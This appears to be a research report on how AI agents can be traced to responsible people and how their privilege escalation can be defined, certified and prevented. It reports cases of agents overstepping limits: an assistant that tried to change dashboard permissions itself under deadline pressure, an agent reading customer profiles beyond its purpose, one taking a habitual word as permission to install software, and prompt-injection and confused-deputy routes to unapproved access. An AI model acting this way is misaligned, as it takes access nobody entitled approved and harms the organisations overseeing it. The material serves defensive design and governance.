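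The same experiment suggests that the part of HAID that identifies people would not, by itself, block an injected instruction. *aiAuthZ* attributes the blocking in its own system to a list of approved payees. Knowing whose agent made the request did not help, because the user's instruction and the injected one both reached the bank under the user's authority.

An injection can't add a new recipient or a larger budget to the list HAID depends on, because the system fixed both before the agent read anything hostile. But an injection can still influence how the agent uses its permissions, such as which flight it buys for under $600 or what it writes to Bob. The developers acknowledge a version of this weakness and say that a rival system, CaMeL, is better at catching manipulated content inside a permitted action. Strict lists also work badly when the user can't name the recipient in advance,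 such as when the task is to pay whichever supplier sent the latest invoice.

None of these results tests HAID as a whole. AgentDojo has no chain of agents across several organisations and no human pseudonyms to trace. If the accountant booked through a HAID agent, the airline's record would lead to a pseudonym that stands for one real person. To learn that this person was the accountant, the airline would need help from someone who could link the pseudonym to a name.

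## Can outsiders trace an agent on the open internet to a responsible person?

Suppose a travel firm's agent is comparing prices for a group outing. It misreads a small theatre's booking page and reserves all 300 seats for Saturday's performance without paying, so nobody else can buy a ticket. The firm's directory lists the agent, its identifier and its sponsor, but the theatre can't search the directory and doesn't know the firm is involved. The theatre's web server has recorded an internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers, and a name for the visiting program, which the program's developer can set to anything.

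The theatre needs to know which operator's systems sent the requests, so it can complain to someone who can stop the agent. To recover its losses, it may also need the name of the person or company behind the agent. Some operators already prove which requests on the open web are theirs. Identifying the person or company is a separate service, and most work on it is still in proposals and pilots.

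### Signed web requests

HTTP is the protocol that browsers and other programs use to request web pages. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard also known as RFC 9421, lets a program sign those requests. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends to outside services in this way. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, uses parts of the same standard in a system called Web Bot Auth. In outline, the check works like this:

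1. The operator creates a pair of keys. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI holds the private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can fetch. The user handles neither.
2. The operator's software signs parts of each request. The standard lets the signer choose which parts, such as the website's name, the page and whether the request reads or submits data. The signer can also include an expiry time.
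3. The request arrives with its signature and information that identifies the right public key.
4. The theatre, or Cloudflare on its behalf, uses that key to check that the signature matches the request as received and has not expired.
5. The theatre decides whether to serve the agent, limit it or turn it away.

The theatre needs no prior arrangement with OpenAI, so the method is practical for a website that strangers visit all day. Two SPIFFE trust domains, by contrast, must exchange files before either accepts the other's credentials.

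The signature protects only the parts of the request it covers. If it covers the theatre's name but not the page, someone who obtained a signed request could reuse the signature on a different request to the theatre until the signature expired. The signature would fail at any other website. Encrypted connections make signed requests hard to intercept.

A valid signature identifies OpenAI and not the user because OpenAI signs on behalf of all its users. If ChatGPT agent had reserved the 300 seats, the theatre could not tell from the signatures alone whether one user was responsible or 300. The theatre could send OpenAI the times of the reservations, and OpenAI could look for the matching sessions in its records. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to name the user to the theatre. It could instead stop the session without naming anyone, which may be all the theatre wants.

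The theatre learns less from this method about operators it doesn't already know, because anyone with a web address can publish a key. If the travel firm signed its agent's requests, the theatre could trace the signature to the firm's website and probably find a telephone number there. But a fraudster could publish a key at an address registered under a false name, and the signature would be just as valid. The theatre could tell that the same key holder had returned and block that key, but it wouldn't know whom to bill.

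### A registry that holds the name

In AI Frontiers, a magazine funded by the Center for AI Safety, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose tracing agents through pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. These let a third party connect an agent to a responsible legal person (a human or a company) without showing that person's name in every transaction. Participants designed the proposal at an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry.

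The travel firm would first register its agent with a third-party registry, which would tie the agent to the firm. The registry could also hold an "agent profile". Hadfield and colleagues want every profile to include the underlying model, the evaluations it has undergone, the company that provides the agent, the legal person the agent acts for, and the agent's permissions and who approved them. Other fields could vary by industry.

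The agent would then receive an identifier to show to websites. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the car's owner. The comparison fits the tracing but not the word "pairwise". Every passer-by sees the same plate, whereas in existing sign-in systems a pairwise identifier is different for each service that receives it. The article does not explain how the registry would create these identifiers. One common method is to compute a hash of three values:

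identifier = H(secret, agent, website).

The theatre and a hotel would receive different values for the same agent. Because only the registry has the secret, neither could work out the other's value, so they could not compare records to follow the agent around the web. The registry could still recognise both values as belonging to the same agent.

When the agent arrived, the theatre could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it existed, or ask the registry for parts of the profile. Hadfield and colleagues leave the choice to the theatre because the risk varies. A theatre might let any agent read its programme but require a registered identifier to reserve more than ten seats.

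The theatre would go back to the registry after discovering the blocked seats. Hadfield and colleagues write that outsiders could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", but also that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release it only through due process of law, after an agent had caused harm. If the registry released names in response to any complaint, a competitor or a stalker could invent one to learn who uses an agent. But if a court had to order the release, the theatre might spend more on lawyers than it lost on the seats. The registry could also forward the theatre's complaint to the firm without revealing the firm's name, and release the name only if the firm failed to respond. That would settle many small disputes, provided the registry had up-to-date contact details.

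Blocking an agent is also difficult. If the registry computes each identifier from the agent, the travel firm can register a fresh copy that the theatre won't recognise. If it uses the firm's identity instead, the block will hold, but the theatre won't be able to tell the firm's agents apart. The registry could issue both kinds of identifier. Hadfield and colleagues recognise that operators can copy, split and merge agents, and they want registries to track each agent's ancestry. They also want the system to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds. A registry could hardly check a company's documents for each of those, so short-lived agents would probably have to inherit a parent's registration.

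The theatre also has to decide which registries to trust. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST by the identity software vendor SpruceID, recommends trust registries and shared formats so that separate organisations can check an agent's identity and permissions. SpruceID also wants each agent's identity record to include a delegation chain that ends at a responsible legal person. The company has a commercial interest in this recommendation because it sells such products, but the theatre does need some list of trusted registries, because otherwise a fraudster could set up a registry and vouch for their own agents.

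Hadfield and colleagues argue that industry could start with existing standards, without new laws or a new government body. That would let the scheme begin sooner, but the travel firm would have little reason to join until enough websites asked for an identifier.

### China's registration platform and identity codes

China has gone further towards issuing identities to agents, led by its government. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) announced that the country's internet regulator, planning commission and industry ministry had jointly issued guidelines on 8 May. The regulator's reasons include privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's translated *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*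 (2026).

Accounts differ on how firmly the authorities have committed to the planned registration platform. Bengio and colleagues write that the guidelines call for a centralised platform. In the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the authorities are to "explore" creating platforms. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, which summarises a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, also says the platform is being explored. It quotes a lawyer who regards the guidelines as a supporting document for an earlier AI policy. It is safer to read the guidelines as a commitment only to explore the idea, because this follows the wording of the clause.

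According to the same translation, people could look up an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols and compliance certifications on the platform. The list does not include the user or a human sponsor. If the travel firm had bought its agent from a software company, the theatre might identify the software company but not the travel firm.

The technical standards are more definite. *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, 2026) describes GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part series on connecting agents that more than 70 companies helped to write. Part 2 covers identity codes, and Part 3 covers registration, accounts, credentials and authentication. A registration service provider verifies the agent, then creates an account, allocates a unique code and issues credentials. It can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.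 Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The ministry promises that each code will belong to a single agent, but, as with other identifiers, how much this helps an investigator depends on what counts as a single agent. Bengio and colleagues report that the standards are meant to cover both software packages and individual instances.

The ministry's explanation does not specify what a provider must learn about the people behind an agent or when it may tell an outsider who they are, which are the most important questions for the theatre.

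China's identity codes for agents are voluntary for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports that officials plan to make the code standards mandatory after pilot projects. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code. More than 2,000 agents serving key industries received codes at a Beijing conference promoting the standards, according to Lin and Zhang's *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (2026). This shows that providers can issue codes, but not yet that a victim can use one to find the person responsible for an agent.

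Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reports that China's wider digital plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards for agent identifiers but does not yet prescribe how to authenticate agents or establish their authority to act for users. Part 3 of the existing series offers guidance on authentication, so part of the remaining work is deciding which methods will become compulsory.

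| | Web Bot Auth | Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers | China's identity codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the agent | Its operator, with a published key | A third-party registry | A registration service provider |
| What the website can recognise | The operator | A registered agent, under an identifier made for that website | A registered agent, under its own code |
| Who could lead the theatre to the person | The operator, from its account records | The registry or an escrow holder | Unsettled; the planned platform would show the developer |
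| Stage in late 2026 | In use | Proposal | Voluntary standards, with pilots planned |

The systems could work together. The theatre could use a signature to recognise OpenAI immediately, and check a registry only when it needed to know more about an agent from an unfamiliar operator.

### Fraud, redress and incident response

Registries could help prevent fraud. A ticket tout could run 300 agents that each reserve one seat and look like 300 separate customers. Security engineers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. If a registry gave all the agents one person is responsible for the same identifier at the theatre, the theatre could limit each person to eight seats without learning any names. The limit would work only if the registry checked who was registering, since the tout could otherwise invent 300 people.

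*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying agents' identities to physical hardware, partly to prevent attacks of this kind. A tout who needed a separate device for every identity would have to spend much more than one who could create accounts with a script. But the proposal is an individual's experimental draft, not an adopted standard, and a permanent link to a device also makes the agent's owner easier to track.

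The name matters most when a victim seeks redress. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. The theatre's loss on a Saturday performance may be small, but an agent could also empty someone's bank account. Once the victim has a name, the ordinary law on negligence and employers' liability can begin to apply.

A registry could also help before anyone discusses blame. The theatre can block the agent from its own site but, as with Chan and colleagues' flooded forums, that doesn't stop it on other sites. A registry could suspend the agent's registration, as the Chinese standards allow providers to do, and every website that checked would then refuse the agent. The registry could also alert the firm, which would probably want to know because most operators don't intend their agents to malfunction.

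### Surveillance and the power of the registry

The same records could show what people do online. People can now look for a divorce lawyer or a clinic without giving a name. If websites required agents to present registered identifiers, a search made through an agent would leave a record that a third party could connect to the person. Pairwise identifiers would prevent the lawyer and the clinic from linking their records of the same person, but would not protect that person from the registry itself, or from an intruder or government with access to its records. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that centralised registries may expose sensitive information and recommend that registries collect little data, under clear rules about who may use it.

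How much the registry learns about an agent's activity depends partly on technical choices. If every website checks each arriving agent with the registry, the registry receives a record of the agent's visits. SpruceID recommends a way to check for revoked credentials without creating such a record. The issuer publishes a long list showing the status of many credentials, and the website downloads the whole list and looks up one entry, so the issuer can't tell which agent the website was checking. A registry could similarly give an agent a batch of identifiers in advance, so that the agent wouldn't have to request a new one at each website.

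These measures reduce the number of records but can't remove the link to a name, because tracing depends on it. Escrow can split that link between two organisations, one that knows which registration an identifier belongs to and one that knows whose registration it is. An intruder would then have to break into both, but a government with authority over both could still order them to combine their records. Legal process protects a dissident only as well as the courts in the registry's country do, which is a strong reason not to require registration for reading, searching or asking questions.

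The concern is greater where the state plans the identity system. Biometric Update notes that China's plan also seeks wider use of the national online identity authentication service, which is for people and separate from the agent identity system. If the government connected the two, each agent's code could lead to a verified citizen. That would make fraud easier to investigate and make it almost impossible to use agents anonymously.

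Registries would also gain power over who can do business. If a travel firm's registration were suspended by mistake, its agents could be locked out of every hotel and airline that required registration. Rules on notice and appeal would help, as would a choice of registries. Drake's proposal is federated, so several registries would share the work. But competing registries may attract customers by checking less, and websites would then have to decide which registries to accept. If a few large companies made that decision for most websites, an operator they rejected would have no alternative.

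Identification requirements would burden small developers more than large ones. Publishing a key for signed requests takes little more than a web address and some technical skill, but a full agent profile may require evaluations and legal paperwork that a student with a weekend project does not have. The Chinese ministry argues that common standards will lower the cost of connecting systems. This could benefit a small company that now has to adapt its agent to every platform. Both effects are plausible, and the balance depends mainly on how much a registry requires before it issues an identifier. A scheme that required only a verified contact, with more for risky work, would preserve much of the saving.

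### People who will not register

All these benefits depend on the agent's operator taking part. Someone who wants to block the theatre's seats can download an open-weight model and run it on a rented server. No AI company then signs the agent's requests or keeps its logs, and the person has good reason not to register. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They warn that people can tamper with these models and use them without oversight, although the models are also particularly useful for research and customisation. A rule that applied only to AI companies would therefore miss capable agents run by the people most likely to misuse them.

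Compulsory registration doesn't solve this. A person willing to commit fraud will also ignore a registration law, or register through a shell company or with a stolen identity. If the identity is stolen, the registry would lead the theatre to an innocent person. Hadfield and colleagues also raise the possibility of an AI system that runs itself on poorly monitored computers and has no human principal to list in a registry.

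The objection rules out any claim that registration will make all agents traceable. There is still a case for registering the travel firm's agent, whose owner meant no harm and would have paid for the mistake. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the damage agents do to outsiders comes from careless operators rather than malicious ones. If most of it is accidental, voluntary registration could help a great deal.

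#### Refusing unidentified agents

Supporters of agent IDs rely on services to give malicious operators a reason to identify their agents. A theatre, for example, can refuse a reservation from an unregistered agent without finding its owner. Hadfield and colleagues suggest asking agents for identification, and sometimes further information, before they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. They compare this with the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Chan and colleagues' milder version is to cap requests from agents without IDs, so that an unidentified agent could reserve two theatre seats but not 300.

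This works best when an agent needs something that only a few well-supervised businesses supply. A bank already checks its customers and can lose its licence if it doesn't. The theatre has less reason to be strict, because an honest visitor it turns away may buy tickets somewhere else.

To refuse unidentified agents, a service must be able to tell them from people, but an agent can use an ordinary browser and claim to be a human customer. Hadfield and colleagues concede that identity systems may force people to prove that they are not agents. Even an accurate filter could impose this on many people. Suppose that 10,000 people and 100 disguised agents visit the theatre's website in a day. A filter that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly stops 2% of the people would stop 95 agents and 200 people, so about two-thirds of the visitors asked to prove themselves would be human. Some of these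 people would give up, and others would have to show identification to a website that had never needed it.

The theatre can reduce this burden by checking only large reservations, or avoid it by limiting everyone to eight unpaid seats. That limit would have prevented the original accident without identifying anyone, but it would not stop a tout with 300 false accounts, so the theatre may still want identification for a popular show.

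Strict checks may also push agents elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues argue that an agent shut out of banks could turn to cryptocurrencies, which they describe as lacking an identity layer and a way to reverse transactions. Banks would be safer, but investigators could find it harder to trace the money. Honest users of unregistered agents would also lose access, including a researcher who runs an open-weight model so that private data stays on a personal computer.

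Refusal does not protect the theatre from an agent that breaks in through a flaw in the booking software, because the agent bypasses the point where the theatre would ask for an identifier. The theatre has to repair the flaw, and investigators have to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as the internet address and the server rental company's records. Those records may lead to a customer who paid under a real name, but the search may end there if they lead to a stolen card.

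## What counts as an agent raising its own privileges?

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (November 2026), the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to a company's systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that a deadline fell the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried to change the permissions itself. Nobody had told it to, and there was no attacker. Vuppala doesn't say whether the attempt succeeded, and one person's recollection can't show how often agents do this. But it is a reason for a ban on escalation to cover agents doing ordinary work as well as hijacked ones.

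The test also shows how hard such a ban is to word. The assistant was trying to give a person access, so a rule against agents "modifying their own privileges", the phrase in the six-agency guidance, would not literally apply. The team's setup of the assistant's account also matters, because if the account could already change permissions, the assistant was misusing a power it had rather than seeking one nobody had given it.

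### A working definition

Under a definition that fits the test, an agent escalates privileges when its actions give it or anyone else access that nobody entitled to grant that access had approved.

The words "something it does" exclude administrators' mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term "privilege compromise" when an agent gains more access than its function needs, including through a misconfiguration or a role it inherits by accident. An agent that receives too much access when it is first set up fits their description, but it hasn't raised its own privileges.

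The word "entitled" matters because a willing user isn't always the right person to approve access. Vuppala invents an employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard and then, because the dashboard's owner is away, asks it to skip the approval. Her sign-in is genuine and she consents, but she can't approve her own access, so the assistant would be escalating if it did as she asked.

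An agent can also do harm without escalating. *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, describes an agent that reconciles accounts. When it meets an error it can't explain, it looks for clues in the profiles of wealthy customers. Its permissions allow this, although nobody meant it to read those profiles. The agent gains no new permissions, so this is misuse of a permission it already had, and a ban on escalation would not prevent it. The company would need to narrow the agent's access or check what the agent uses it for.

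*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines escalation more broadly, as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request. The reconciliation agent would be escalating under this definition, which is attractive because customers lose the same privacy whatever permissions the agent had. However, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum set of actions is often unknown in advance. An agent that opened one irrelevant file while looking for the right one would also count as escalating. To limit their study, they assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them, but Vuppala's test is a counterexample.

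*Conflux* (2026) defines an action as privilege escalation if anyone who influenced it lacked permission for it. Suppose Ava writes a document and asks an agent to follow it. If only Ava can edit the document, the agent can safely follow it. If an attacker can edit it too, following it may be an escalation, even though the agent's permissions haven't changed. This definition captures what is wrong with prompt injection, but to apply it, a company must know which of the many things an agent read affected its decision.

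These broader definitions are useful for designing defences. The narrower definition is more practical for a rule that an organisation must follow and an auditor must check, because the auditor can compare an agent's access on two dates and ask who approved the difference.

### The confused deputy

Long before AI agents, users could get programs to use privileges that the users themselves lacked. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission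 to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The user had no such permission and had only typed a file name. Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It wrote the statistics on the company's authority and the debugging information on the user's, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply. The code was correct until the company added the licence.

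Tymshare tried letting the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have had to hand over a capability for the billing file to direct output there, and the user had none.

An AI agent is in a worse position than the compiler. It may act for its user, for the company that runs it and, if someone deceives it, for whoever wrote the web page it is reading. The compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, but a language model receives instructions and data together as text.

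The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the purchasing agent in their example as a confused deputy, because it approves payments for an intruder who could not approve them directly. The log looks legitimate because it correctly names the agent. In another example, an insider who is not in the IT group asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

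Under the working definition, both cases are escalations, because the agents gave people access that nobody had approved for them. The agents gained no access themselves, so an auditor who looked for changes in their permissions would find none. A rule that covers only an agent's own privileges would miss both cases.

### Permission and authority

An agent can also get a more privileged program to act for it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permissions, which are the actions the system's rules let it take directly, from its authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. If Alice can read a file and sends Bob copies of it, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission to.

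Suppose an online shop uses an agent to maintain its website. The agent edits a build file, which lists the steps for turning source code into a working website. A separate build service runs whatever steps the file contains. The service can write to the payments database, because new versions of the website sometimes require changes to it.

| Action | Does the agent have permission? | Can the agent bring it about? |
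|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the build file | Yes | Yes |
| Start a build | Yes | Yes |
| Run other commands on the build server | No | Yes, by adding them to the build file |
| Change payment records | No | Yes, through the build service |
| Publish a new version of the website | No | Yes, through the build service |
| Read staff salaries | No | No; the build service can't reach them either |

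A reviewer who looked up the agent's permissions would find only the first three actions and might reasonably approve them. If the agent used the build file to change a payment, the database would record `10:20 build-service changed payment 8841`. To connect that entry to the agent, an investigator would have to compare it with the history of edits to the build file. The company also couldn't fix the problem by removing the agent's access to the payments database, because the agent has none.

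Authority depends on how other programs behave as well as on their permissions. If the build service rejected any step that touched payments, the agent would lose that power even though its own permissions stayed the same. Miller and Shapiro point out that "least privilege" can mean either the fewest permissions or the least authority. The website agent may already have the fewest permissions its job allows, but it still has far too much authority.

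*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and determined which of them each agent could bring about in each mode, and with whose participation.

OpenCode has a Build mode for doing work and a Plan mode mainly for planning. Plan mode restricts the agent's ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent could still change files by running commands through the shell, a text interface to the computer. In both modes, the agent could produce the same 537 outcomes without the user's participation. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removed the shell, and the agent could produce only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in its default mode.

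The researchers chose the 599 outcomes, and the totals weight trivial and disastrous outcomes equally. The totals also show what an agent could do, not how often it would do it. Even so, the OpenCode result is a good reason not to treat a mode's name or a list of blocked tools as evidence of what an agent can't do.

### Six routes to more access

The website agent could gain or use extra access in several ways, and a ban on privilege escalation covers some of them more clearly than others.

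| Route | Example | Does a ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Granting itself a role | The agent adds its account to the database administrators' group | Plainly |
| Using a credential it came across | It finds a forgotten password in the source code and signs in to the payments database | Plainly, if the ban covers gaining access as well as changing permissions |
| Creating a sub-agent with wider access | It starts a sub-agent that can write to the payments database | Plainly |
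| Acting through a more privileged program | It edits the build file so that the build service changes a payment | Disputed |
| Combining harmless permissions | It reads customers' addresses in one system and publishes them through another | Disputed |
| Accumulating access over time | It keeps the access it received for ten finished tasks | Disputed |

A rule needs careful wording to cover the forgotten password. Nobody gave the agent this password, and the fact that the database accepts it doesn't show that the agent had permission to sign in, though an operator might argue that it does. The agent also changes no settings, so a ban on "modifying" privileges would not cover this case.

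A sub-agent with wider access than its parent breaks the rule of attenuation. A sub-agent with the same access is a less obvious problem. Chen and colleagues found that agents started by Codex could do as much as the agent that started them. This adds no new powers, but an operator who disables the parent must also find the sub-agents it started.

People disagree about the build service because the agent is supposed to use it. Every legitimate edit takes effect through a more privileged program, so a company that banned this route would stop the agent from doing its job. But a changed payment does the same damage whether the agent makes the change itself or through the build service. A company can settle the question by listing outcomes that the agent must not bring about by any route. "The agent must not change payment records" covers the build file, the forgotten password and the sub-agent,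 while "the agent has no access to the payments database" arguably covers only direct access.

For combinations, Ji and colleagues give an example from Android phones. One app can read a user's email credentials but isn't meant to send them anywhere, and another can use the internet but can't read them. Together, the two apps can send the credentials to a stranger. A single agent that holds both permissions can do this alone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this "semantic privilege escalation". For a sequence of actions a₁ to aₙ and an intended scope S,

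effect(aᵢ) is within S for every i, but effect(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) is not.

A system that checks each action separately will allow all of them. But the agent held both permissions from the start and gained no new ones, so under the working definition this is misuse rather than privilege escalation, unless the company had ruled out combining them. The survey's definition also requires someone to have written down the intended scope, S. If the company recorded only a list of separate permissions, an auditor has no intended scope to compare with the result.

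Whether accumulating access counts as an agent raising its own privileges is disputed, because a human may have approved every step. Suppose the website agent needed the customer database in March, the email system in April and the advertising account in May. If each approval was for one task, the agent should have lost the access when the task ended, and continuing to use it goes beyond what anyone approved. If the approvals had no end date, the agent broke no rule, but by June it has access to all three, which nobody would have granted together.

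### Can anyone certify that an agent cannot escalate?

A buyer or regulator might want a guarantee that an agent will never gain access to the payments database. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models an access-control system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. One command might let the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it, and others can add or remove rows and columns.

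A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell of the access table that didn't contain it before. Owners can always give away their own rights, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted people from the table before testing for leaks. For an agent, this means removing the human approvers and checking whether the agent could still obtain the right.

"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every access-control system that records rights in a table, whether a particular right can leak. The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Rows stand for sections of the tape, rights stand for the symbols, and a particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm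 can always predict whether a Turing machine will reach that state.

The result has held up. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects two errors in other parts of the 1976 paper. It also shows that no algorithm can always decide whether a specific program can gain a specific right over a specific object, which is the narrower question a buyer would ask.

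But the result applies to systems in general, and a company needs an answer only for its own. If every command makes just one change to the table, an algorithm can always decide whether a right can leak, although Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too limited to be realistic. An algorithm can also decide this if no command can create new rows or columns, but it would probably take impractically long for large systems.

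Take-grant is a more useful restricted model. It represents a system as a network of arrows. If the agent has a "take" arrow to the build service, it can acquire any right the service holds. If it has a "grant" arrow to a program, it can pass its own rights to that program. Programs can also create new objects and give up rights. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) showed that an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the network, whether a right can spread. This works even if programs can create unlimited objects, so it may still be possible to analyse a system in which agents start sub-agents.

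Take-grant achieves this by allowing only a few fixed rules, which may not match those of a real company. Other models are workable too. Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* calls it a "myth" that the question is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own files, and gives an efficient algorithm for one well-known scheme of that kind.

#### What a certificate could cover

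A certifier can therefore give a guarantee for a particular system with suitably restricted rules, but can't promise a tool that will assess every system. When an exact answer isn't possible, the certifier can assume the worst about every program. Miller and Shapiro explain that this produces either a reliable "no", meaning the agent can't gain the permission whatever the programs do, or a "maybe". A "maybe" could reflect a real danger or an overcautious assumption, and a company may have to simplify its rules to turn it into a "no".

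The exact question matters too. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), a study of a newer access-control model, notes that natural variations on the question can differ enormously in difficulty. A certificate with only the words "cannot escalate" omits which right and object were considered, and which trusted people the certifier assumed would never grant that right.

A certifier could correctly prove that the website agent will never gain permission to write to the payments database, and the agent could still change payments through the build service. To catch this, the certifier could draw a "take" arrow from the agent to the build service, treating the agent as able to take all of the service's rights. The proof would also not cover passwords left in source code or flaws in the software that enforces the rules, unless the certifier included them in the model.

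*SoK* (2025) also argues that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance, because predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem. That is the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve for every program. The paper's conclusion goes too far, because a result about all possible agents and inputs doesn't prevent people from testing one agent and estimating how often it misbehaves. A certifier also doesn't need to predict whether an agent will try to change a payment if the system would refuse the attempt.

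### What "unsupervised" means

The second rule bars agents from widening access without a human's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human involvement at several points, through live monitoring and interruption, mandatory approval for decisions, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Under the rule, monitoring or auditing a change of access cannot replace approving it.

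The strictest arrangement requires approval for each increase. In Vuppala's design, Emily sees exactly what the assistant will submit, and her confirmation covers one request for viewing access to one dashboard. A different dashboard or level of access needs a new confirmation, and the dashboard's designated approver still has to agree. The approval must also be unmistakable. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports that an agent at a university laboratory treated "continué", which its user habitually used to mean "keep talking", as permission to install software. Finally, the approval has to come from a person, and Vuppala warns that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can click the button itself.

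A human can also approve a class of increases in advance, such as read access to any test database until Friday. An agent that uses this approval isn't escalating its own privileges, because someone entitled to grant the access has already done so. This works only if the class has clear limits. Approval for "whatever access the task requires" leaves the agent to decide what it needs, a decision the rule reserves for a human.

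An increase in privileges is unsupervised unless a human entitled to grant it approved it, individually or as part of a clearly defined class, before it took effect. Reviewing it afterwards doesn't satisfy the rule. If an agent gives itself access on Friday evening and a manager reviews the change on Monday, the agent has had the weekend to use that access. The manager can remove the access and perhaps restore altered records, but can't take back confidential information the agent has already sent to others. Later review still helps find increases that nobody approved.

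The word "human" excludes some arrangements that look like supervision. In one Codex mode, the user reviews certain requests, and in another, a second AI model does. Chen and colleagues found that in each mode, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes needed a reviewer as well as the agent. Only the mode with the user as reviewer could meet the rule. Human involvement also varies greatly between modes of the same product. Without a model reviewer, Gemini CLI needed the user's confirmation for 473 of 552 outcomes in its default mode and for seven in its "Yolo" mode. A company that describes its agents as supervised should therefore say which mode they run in.

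## How can unsupervised escalation be prevented, and how well does prevention work?

A company can instruct an agent never to widen its own access, but this works only if the model follows the instruction, and a prompt injection may cause it not to. A limit that holds whatever the model does has to be enforced by a component outside the agent that the agent can't change.

Vuppala's redesigned assistant, described in Biometric Update, connects to the analytics application through an endpoint that can only look up who has access. A separate provisioning service holds the permission to change access, and the assistant never receives that service's credential. If the assistant tries to give Emily access directly, the application identifies the caller and rejects the request. It would do so whether a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning had prompted the request.

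A company can undo this separation by accident. The online shop's website agent can edit the build file, and if the shop keeps its access rules in the same folder, the agent may be able to rewrite those too. The shop has to keep the agent from reaching the rules, the program that enforces them, the credential used to grant access, and the log of refusals, either directly or through the build service.

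### One request from start to finish

Suppose the shop's checkout page stops working, and the website agent needs the payment service's error log, which it doesn't have permission to read. The following steps combine Vuppala's design with the approval gateway that Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026).

1. The agent asks. At 14:00 it submits a structured request that contains its identifier, the name of the log, permission to read it once and a limit of 20 minutes. If the reply gets lost and the agent asks again, the system returns the original request number and doesn't create a second request.
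2. A policy engine checks. This is a program that compares requests with written rules. One rule bars the agent from payment records, so a request for those would end here. No rule settles requests for the error log, so the engine sends this one to a person.
3. A person sees the exact action. The gateway writes the approval card from the request itself and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted.
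4. The person approves. The engineer in charge of the payment service uses a passkey, a cryptographic key on a phone that the agent can't operate. The phone signs a hash of the request, so the approval is no use for any other request.
5. The provisioning service makes the grant. It takes the details from the approved record and ignores anything the agent says about them. It also checks that the engineer still has authority over the log.
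6. The grant ends. The agent uses it up by reading the log once. If the agent never reads the log, the grant expires at 14:20.

European payment rules already require something similar of banks. The code that approves a remote payment must be tied to the amount and payee shown to the customer, and changing either invalidates the code.

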